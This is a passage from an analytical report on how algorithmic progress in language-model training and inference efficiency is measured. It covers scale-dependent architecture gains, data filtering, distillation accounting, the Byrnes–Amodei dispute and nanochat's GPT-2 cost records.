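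The remaining gap may be larger than 6.5-fold, because the two totals seem to cover different lengths of time. The paper gives yearly rates of 2.83-fold for Ho and colleagues and 2.1-fold for its own total. At those rates, reaching 22,000-fold takes less than ten years, while reaching 3,360-fold takes about eleven. Over eleven years, progress at 2.83-fold a year would come to about 93,000-fold, leaving a factor of 28 unexplained.

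### How one invention can look like years of progress

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers once and never improve their methods again, but quadruple their compute every year. On the two fitted curves, the LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer trained with $C$ FLOP is proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or $C^{1.39}$. The efficiency gain is therefore proportional to $C^{0.39}$.

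| Year | Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Efficiency gain over LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 91× |
| 1 | $4.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 156× |
| 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 267× |
| 3 | $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 457× |

The gain over LSTMs rises by a factor of $4^{0.39}$, or about 1.7, every year. An analyst who assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale would conclude that methods improved by 71% a year, even though nobody invented a new method after year 0. A developer who stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP would see a single 91-fold gain and no further progress.

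*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point and calls this way of counting "super confusing". The count is still correct for some purposes, because matching the year 3 model with an LSTM would take 457 times as much compute. The mistake is to assume that the gain would have grown without the larger training runs.

This is also why the measured improvement depends so much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 63% yearly improvement for mixture-of-experts Transformers only when they compare them with LSTMs, whose curve has a different slope. The same models show no improvement over dense Transformers.

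Measured against a 2017-style Transformer, the modern design's gain would grow by only about 6% a year if compute grew fourfold yearly, because the two designs have similar exponents (0.089 and 0.093). Forecasters estimating how quickly researchers are now improving their methods should therefore use a recent baseline. Davidson guesses that AI companies already do this by comparing new methods with ones from a few months earlier. If so, their internal estimates are inflated much less than estimates that compare today's models with LSTMs.

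The 0% figure is less well supported than the 63% because it rests on the assumption that mixtures of experts save half the compute at every scale. Tian and colleagues found that the saving grows with compute and reaches about sevenfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study in which the saving was twentyfold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and also rose with scale. If the saving does grow, the newer models would improve even compared with dense Transformers.

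A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post about the paper, also argued that twofold is too low. The commenter cited experiments at equal compute in which using one in eight experts gave a threefold gain and using one in 32 a sixfold gain. These models needed three and six times as much data per active parameter to perform at their best, so studies that give both designs the same data per parameter would miss much of the benefit. A higher estimate for mixtures of experts would raise the total gain from architecture but also strengthen the case that architectural gains depend on scale.

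### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360-fold figure depends on extending the LSTM curve much further than anyone has tested it. By the $6ND$ rule, the team's largest LSTM took roughly $10^{17}$ FLOP to train and its largest Transformer about twice that. Reaching $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP extends the Transformer curve by nearly five powers of ten. Matching that Transformer with an LSTM would take 3,360 times as much compute, or $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This is about twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and more than eight powers of ten beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments.

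Small errors in the slopes therefore have a very large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The low end would leave a factor of 45 unexplained, and the high end would exceed the gain being explained. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total across this range, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of 3,360.

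The curves fit the data closely, and the statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001. The larger risk is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned. If they were all equally poorly tuned, the size of the gap would be wrong but its growth would be about right. If the larger LSTMs were tuned worse than the smaller ones, the LSTM curve would look too flat and the extrapolated gain would be much too large.

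The team made a serious effort to tune the models. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at 11 model widths and used the results to predict the best learning rate for every size. They also tested two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than single-layer ones at every scale. They left out dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

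But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might reduce the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap. The LSTMs also received training signals from at most 32 tokens back, which may have limited the larger ones. On the other hand, all the models worked with only 128 tokens of context, and longer texts would probably have favored the Transformers.

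The experiments used one dataset, so they can't show whether better data changes the slope. They also don't cover innovations after 2023 or any training after pretraining. Gains from reinforcement learning could well depend on scale too. A model learns from its successful attempts, and Forethought notes that if a model is too weak to succeed reasonably often, it has little to learn from. Some other techniques may become less useful in larger runs. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering the training data helps when training compute is low but stops helping when it is high enough.

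Existing models are of limited use for checking the slopes. In Epoch AI's sixfold estimate, better methods raise capability by the same amount at every compute budget. An improvement that depends on scale would instead change $k$, the benefit of additional compute. Testing for this would require comparing old and new methods at several very different budgets. Epoch AI leaves that test for future work.

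*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, comes closer to such a test. They compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They measured each model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within them, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced parameters and data. This suggests that the two companies' methods have similar slopes. But both families are Transformers from 2024, which Gundlach and colleagues would also expect to have similar slopes.

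### Evidence from other experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. It puts the Transformer in the second group and estimates its gain at 20 to 50 times, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. In English-French translation, the smaller Transformer took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to train and did at least as well as a rival that took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, a 23-fold gain. The larger one took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and did about as well as a group of convolutional models that took $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, a 52-fold gain.

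These figures help check the extrapolation because the models used tens to hundreds of times more compute than those of Gundlach and colleagues. The fitted curves put the retro Transformer's gain over an LSTM at around 90 for the smaller budget and 170 for the larger one, three to four times more than the translation results suggest. The translation results come from a different task and don't compare the Transformer with plain LSTMs, so they don't refute the extrapolation, but they give some reason to suspect that it is too high.

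Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments, training small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured the efficiency gain as the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
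| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Attention heads share keys and values | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

A figure below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. The two attention changes were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one, as we would expect if they help mainly at scale. But neither clearly helped in the larger model, so the experiment doesn't show that they would help in a still larger one.

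The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. The larger model reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without modification. The version with sparse attention should therefore have reached 3.542 in fewer steps, which would give a gain above 1 instead of 0.96.

Sanderson and colleagues class layer normalization and rotary encoding as compute-independent, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, these techniques would contribute very little to large models, and tests on small models would overstate their benefit. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

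In these experiments, unlike those of Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. The product was 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, and the measured gains were 3.48 and 1.80. The two studies' results may differ because of the components chosen. Sanderson and colleagues combined only two changes that affect the loss, and those two may work well together.

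### If training compute stopped growing

Scale dependence matters most for predicting what would happen if regulation, a shortage of power or chips, or a lack of money stopped training runs from getting larger. Developers would lose the improvement that comes directly from more compute, and the gains from methods like the Transformer would also stop growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model. Let $A$ be the quality of the available methods and $T$ the amount of training compute. In the usual model, capability is $A \times T$, so better methods always help. In the extreme one, it is

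$$\min(A, T) \times T,$$

which means that a developer can't benefit from methods more advanced than its compute can support. With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 does nothing until compute grows as well.

Real progress probably lies between these two models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, better methods may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a small model's training efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year without larger runs, or 2.2-fold with better data. Methods have therefore improved at a fixed, small amount of compute, but more slowly than the usual estimates suggest.

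Less compute could also slow the search for new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat the compute used for experiments, $E$, as the only input to research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much additional experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate $g$, efficiency eventually grows at the rate $(\lambda/\beta)g$. Training compute grows alongside experimental compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. If $E$ stopped growing, $A$ would rise only as $t^{1/\beta}$, so each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before.

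Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that, because of this slowdown, AI systems will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is about seven years. These dates come from extending the trend from 2019 to 2025, so the length of the delay is more informative than the dates.

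This slowdown has a different cause from the one Gundlach and colleagues describe. In the time-horizon model, a better method helps equally at every scale, and compute matters because researchers need it for experiments. The two effects could therefore add to each other. But the model's conclusion largely follows from its assumption that only compute can speed up research. In a version where the number of researchers also matters, halving compute growth cuts progress by about 45% instead of 50%. According to the paper, the model would also stop applying if AI systems could accelerate research without more compute.

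Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine took a negligible amount, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

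A GPT-2-sized limit would have allowed innovations such as the Transformer, whose experiments took only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. However, he counts innovations without weighing their value, and an invention that took little compute to develop may be worth much less if nobody can use it in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves put the modern Transformer at about 90 times the efficiency of an LSTM at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 3,360 times at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. The correction to the balance of parameters and data would have had nearly no benefit below $10^{20}$ FLOP, and researchers might not have noticed the mistake.

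Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more compute than they show. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, the typical innovation in this group would take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, and a compute limit that once allowed half of all innovations would allow far fewer.

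On the other hand, researchers might have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a developer expecting ever more compute has little reason to look for methods that work best with a small amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for such methods. Barnett makes a similar argument and adds that researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

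This seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because researchers would probably have found easy ones already. He doesn't rule them out, and thinks compute may limit improvements to data less than improvements to algorithms. Forethought argues that scale dependence could move a forecast in either direction. It lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute, but it also makes the past a poorer guide, because methods that would have failed in smaller runs may work in today's much larger ones.

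If most gains need larger runs, a firm limit on training compute would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of threefold yearly progress suggests. But Forethought thinks a policy that let training runs grow while trying to prevent new methods would probably fail. At a large enough scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so someone would soon notice the difference.

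Recent models offer some evidence that progress doesn't always need record-breaking runs. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI had already passed that level with Grok-3 in February 2025. Anthropic therefore produced better models than Grok-3 with less training compute, although its own runs may still have grown over that period. In February 2026, Ho similarly wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods.

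## How much of the gain is architecture and how much is data

To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, Patel and Han trained old model recipes on new text and new recipes on old text in September 2026. Switching from 2019 text to 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

### Old recipes on new text

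For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe and one public text collection. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For 2025 they used the recipe of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and UltraFineWeb, a far larger and much more carefully filtered collection.

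Patel and Han trained models at five budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. At each budget they varied model size to find the best balance of parameters and tokens, so the gains attributed to architecture and data exclude the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made to that balance in 2022. All the models shared a tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

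On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 9 to 15 for data and 2.8 to 4.6 for recipes. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about recipes to be larger, because they could try only a few of the possible training settings.

They also checked whether a new recipe helps only with new text. At $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP they trained every combination once, 49 in all, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

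$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{effect of recipe} + \text{effect of data}.$$

This explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes noise and any cases where a recipe suited a particular text, so the two kinds of progress look mostly independent.

However, multiplying the two factors overstates total progress threefold. Their product is 44, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gains that add in score multiply in compute only if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 are still good evidence that data mattered more in this experiment.

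### What the experiment leaves out

The comparison starts after developers had adopted the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply that this change alone gave a gain of about 90-fold at $10^{18}$ FLOP, far more than six years of better text did. The share of the gain that comes from architecture therefore depends heavily on the starting year.

GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are also both dense models, so the factor of 3.7 doesn't include the compute saving from mixtures of experts. If a mixture of experts reduced compute by a further factor of three, the gain from recipes would be about 11-fold, almost as large as the gain from data. Tian and colleagues measured a sevenfold saving, which would make the gain from recipes much larger than the gain from data, but their runs were much larger and the saving would probably be smaller at $10^{19}$ FLOP. But the factor of 3.7 also includes optimizers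 and learning-rate schedules, so not all of it comes from architecture.

Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to be careful about what it learns. A large one may still learn from good text when much of its training data is poor. The experiment also doesn't measure the benefit of making larger runs possible, which Patel and Han consider the main benefit of better designs.

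A larger experiment could also favor newer data, because it would show a benefit from the size of modern text collections that this one couldn't detect. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough. Training on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, would have taken 33 passes through OpenWebText.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, one of the collections, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. The Pile's makers wanted variety, so they included medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, which help little with easy questions about ordinary English text. Patel and Han say that tests of coding or problem-solving would probably have given very different numbers.

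### The case that most progress is data progress

Beren Millidge had proposed an experiment of this kind a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025). He suggested training 2022 and 2025 architectures on data from each year, using the same compute, and said he would bet heavily that the data mattered more. He acknowledged that he had little detailed evidence and was relying mostly on his experience in the field.

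Millidge's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 performs vastly better with almost the same architecture and training setup, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages with little quality filtering, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of artificial math, coding and multiple-choice problems. This shows that models can improve greatly without a new architecture. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because Qwen3 was also trained on more data, which takes more compute at a given model size.

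Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. In his view, developers now prepare models for the benchmarks. Llama 2 would probably still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests this. AI companies also spend heavily on this preparation. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. Much of that money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

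Patel and Han's result agrees with Millidge's prediction but doesn't test the mechanism he emphasizes, because most of their collections were different selections from the same web scrape and they didn't study artificial problems or expert-written answers. If those help as much as Millidge thinks, the 12-fold figure is too low for the data that AI companies use.

How much of the gain we attribute to data also depends on whether we measure progress by loss or by benchmark scores. In the comments on *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a forum post that shared Millidge's essay, readers debated whether Gundlach and colleagues' paper supported him. A coauthor of the paper replied that it did not show that better data accounted for all the gain. The paper measures gains in loss, and the link between loss and performance on useful tasks is poorly understood.

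Teaching a model to solve math problems does little to improve its ability to predict Wikipedia text, so data of the kind Millidge describes can't explain much of Ho and colleagues' loss-based estimate. Such data could help explain why estimates based on benchmarks give faster rates of progress.

Some readers also objected to separating data from algorithms, since programs filter the data and a reinforcement learning problem is useless until somebody invents a way to learn from it. This is a fair objection to Millidge's title, but it doesn't support the claim that architecture causes the fall, because neither a filter nor a set of problems is part of the network's structure.

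### What filtering does

A modern pretraining collection is the result of a long series of choices. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes how the open-source Marin project makes them:

1. The team gathers 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens in total.
2. It deletes duplicates, which removes 2.13 trillion tokens.
3. It deletes documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark, so that the model can't memorize the answers. This removes another 13.66 billion tokens.
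4. It sorts the remaining documents into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality.
5. It trains just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups and uses their benchmark scores to predict which mixture will work best.

Because of the last step, the benchmarks influence the training data even after the team has removed the benchmark questions from it. The small runs also use compute that a comparison of final training runs leaves out.

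Filtering helps when compute is limited because every token of spam takes the place of a better one. The benefit should shrink as compute grows and the good text runs out. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on 670 million tokens sampled at random from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web. They applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the sample, and trained models of different sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time.

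Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. Large models could even learn from documents whose words had been shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" next to "Paris".

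Unfiltered text took longer to overtake filtered text when the sample was larger. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would start to beat using a standard filter at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs so far. The prediction extends a trend from samples 24,000 times smaller and covers only dense models, so it could be far off. But it suggests that filtering still saves compute at the scale of today's largest runs.

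Very strict filters stop helping much sooner. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best tier of text got worse beyond about $10^{21}$ FLOP, apparently because they had seen the same documents too many times. Keeping the poorer text and labelling every document with its quality worked better, and the advantage grew with compute.

So the efficiency gain from filtering shrinks with scale, while the gain from the Transformer grows. If Patel and Han's experiment were repeated at $10^{23}$ FLOP, filtering would probably account for less of the gain and larger data collections for more.

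### Synthetic data, distillation and the missing teacher

Developers can also get better data by having a model write it. This synthetic data includes math problems, worked solutions and rephrased versions of existing documents. The developers of Kimi K2 had a model rephrase texts about math and general knowledge, which worked better than training on the originals repeatedly.

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, more directly. In one form, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only which token came next. The student can then learn, for instance, that three other words would have fitted nearly as well. In another form, the student trains on text the teacher has written.

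Either way, analysts usually record only the student's training compute. A fuller count would be

$$C = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + \frac{C_T}{k},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the parameters of the student and the teacher, $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on, $C_T$ is the teacher's own training compute and $k$ is the number of students that share the teacher. The middle term is the compute the teacher needs to process or write the student's text.

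Suppose a teacher model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its student has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. Reaching the student's score without a teacher would have taken $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

| What the analyst counts | Compute (FLOP) | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 30× |
| Also running the teacher | $5.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 6.9× |
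| Also a twentieth of the teacher's training | $8.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.4× |
| Also all of the teacher's training | $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.55× |

The same student looks 30 times as efficient as ordinary training if we leave out the teacher's compute, and about half as efficient if we include it. The second row is right for a company that already has the teacher and wants to know how much compute one more model will take. But if we want to know whether the world now needs less compute to reach this score from scratch, we have to count the teacher in full, and in this example there is no gain. DistilBERT's 33-fold saving also leaves out the teacher's compute.

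*Distillation Scaling Laws* reports that distillation beats ordinary training only when the teacher is large and well trained. If the student has enough compute of its own, ordinary training can do better.

It isn't clear how much of the measured fall in required compute comes from distillation. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. But some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that these techniques explain the size of the fall. It may also be impossible to exclude such models completely. Mohri and colleagues expect AI-written text to make up a growing share of Common Crawl, so any model trained on the web would learn a little from earlier models.

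### Byrnes against Amodei

Estimates of progress in learning methods alone differ even more widely. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His figure covers architectures, optimizers and tokenizers. It excludes data, methods for handling long texts, reinforcement learning, the Transformer itself, and the correction to the balance of parameters and data. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he is far from an expert.

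Amodei gave a much higher figure in January 2025, guessing that progress had risen to about fourfold a year, from the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020. He wrote that AI companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10.

Progress of fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000-fold, which he considers incompatible with how little the Transformer has changed. He suspects that part of this figure comes from double-counting and gives two examples of how that could happen.

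Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It then doubles the number of chips, and the extra communication between them cuts this to 40%. Engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but its entire gain is that it now performs twice as many FLOPs as before. A forecaster who multiplies the twofold growth in compute by the 1.5-fold improvement overestimates the gain as threefold.

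A company might buy chips that work faster with low-precision numbers, and its researchers might find a way to train with such numbers without losing much quality. If this cuts the price of training by a factor of 1.3, the saving could be counted twice, once as better hardware and once as better methods.

One commenter collected figures that support part of this argument. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work in those years, mostly to keep larger groups of chips busy. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing by the same factor every year.

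The simplest reply from Amodei's defenders is that he gave fourfold a year as the current rate, not as an average. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold a year in 2020 to fourfold in early 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120-fold, far less than the 3,000-fold gain that Byrnes finds implausible. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up so much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. But many more researchers now work on the problem.

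Another reply, suggested by Amodei's wording, is that his fourfold guess may well include hardware and the efficient use of it, since he noted just before giving it that the older figure of 1.68 left both out. Taking out a 30% yearly improvement in hardware, the rate Byrnes uses, would leave about threefold for everything else, which might also include data. On this reading, the two men are mostly measuring different things, and the double-counting would come from multiplying Amodei's figure by a separate estimate of hardware progress.

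Byrnes may also have missed some improvements. The commenter who collected the utilization figures listed more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that the Muon optimizer alone gives about a 2x gain. Others pointed out that tests on tiny models can miss gains that appear only at scale. Byrnes accepted some of these points and raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

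Comparing finished models rarely settles such arguments, as one exchange shows. The commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. He took this as a sign of better methods at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. We can't tell who is right from the three sets of results, but we could with Patel and Han's design if somebody trained one of the open recipes on Gopher's text.

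### GPT-2 for $73

We can check such claims against a complete training run from nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, a nanochat model beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, which cost about $73.

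That is a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes offers a rough split:

| Cause | Byrnes's guess | Does it reduce FLOPs? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | No |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | Yes |
| Optimizations for speed | 2.5× | Mostly no |
| Better data | 8× | Yes |

Byrnes chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600. He based the hardware figure on a published trend, but the others are guesses, and he says he didn't check them in detail.

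Training compute offers a partial check on Byrnes's division between savings in FLOPs and savings in price. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the training compute of the $73 run as $4.33 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-2 took about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$, or 44 times as much. Byrnes's factors for the learning algorithm and data multiply to 40, so his division looks about right. The total also comes to 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured for recipes and data together.

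The division between algorithm and data is much less certain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants can't choose better data, FLOP savings since 2019 are at least 27-fold. If nanochat's learning algorithm had improved as much, better data would account for less than a factor of two, instead of a factor of eight. But the speedrun uses a much smaller model than nanochat, and Karpathy found that some of the speedrun's tricks didn't work in nanochat. He also warns that settings tuned on small models don't always suit larger ones.

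Later nanochat records give more direct evidence. In March 2026 Karpathy replaced the training text, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu, with Nvidia's ClimbMix. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37-fold speedup that came mainly from the new data. He had already tried at least three other collections, and all of them made the results worse. Better data is therefore no easier to find than a better architecture, and a newer or more famous collection may not help.

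The measurement is noisy. Karpathy trained the ClimbMix model seven times, and three runs fell short of GPT-2's score, although the average was just above it. Loss is a smoother measure, but he could no longer compare it with earlier records because the new dataset also changed the text he measured it on.

*Speedrunning GPT3* (2026) describes a similar project at a larger scale. Its 4-billion-parameter model comes close to the accuracy of OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, on multiple-choice tests, and its main training run cost between $5,600 and $10,000. The developers claim no new techniques. They combined good data with 4-bit arithmetic and faster software, and of these only the data clearly reduces the number of FLOPs.

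Six days after the switch to ClimbMix, nanochat's record training time fell again, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This time the data stayed the same, and all the improvements came from AI agents that had run their own experiments on a smaller model. Together their changes made training 1.12 times as fast, about a third of the gain from switching to ClimbMix.

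## How many FLOPs an answer of fixed quality takes

The claim that answer quality per FLOP has improved needs evidence about inference as well as training. A method that halves training compute doesn't reduce the FLOPs needed for each answer unless the model is also smaller or needs fewer tokens.

By the usual rule of thumb, an answer takes about

$$F \approx 2\,N\,T,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens the model generates, including any working that the user never sees. A small reasoning model with 10 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. A model ten times as large that answers in 500 tokens uses $10^{14}$, half as much.

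Reading the question also takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, which can reverse the comparison. With a 2,000-token prompt, the small model's total rises to $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP and the large model's to $5 \times 10^{14}$. The large model uses more compute here whenever the prompt is longer than about 560 tokens. So neither a model's size nor the length of its answers is enough to determine which model uses less compute.

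### Image classifiers and early language models

The models in the earliest comparisons each made a single pass over an image or a short text, so answer length didn't matter. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists the FLOPs per pass for many such models. In 2012, AlexNet used 1.42 billion FLOPs to classify a photograph and got 56.5% of the ImageNet test right. In 2019, EfficientNet-B1 used 1.40 billion and got 79.1%.

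That comparison holds compute fixed and lets accuracy rise. The closest match in their list for a comparison at fixed accuracy is between GoogLeNet, which scored 69.8% with 3.00 billion FLOP in 2014, and MobileNet, which scored 70.6% with 1.14 billion in 2017. Inference compute fell 2.6-fold in three years, or about 1.4-fold a year. This is only one pair, and MobileNet's developers had an unusually strong reason to save compute because they were designing for phones.

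Data contributed much less here than in Patel and Han's experiment with language models. EfficientNet-B1 scored 22.6 points higher than AlexNet without extra training images. A version of the same network trained with extra data and a method for using it gained only another 2.4 points at the same inference compute.

The most accurate classifiers still used more and more compute. EfficientNet-L2 reached 90.2% accuracy in 2021 with 1,040 billion FLOP per image, more than 700 times as much as AlexNet. Desislavov and colleagues found the same pattern on GLUE, a set of language tasks, where a new record usually took a lot of compute and another model soon reached a similar score with far less.

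### The densing law

For more recent language models, the best-known estimate counts parameters instead of FLOPs. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N},$$

where $N$ is its actual number of parameters and $\hat{N}$ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. They estimate $\hat{N}$ in four steps:

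1. They train six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text.
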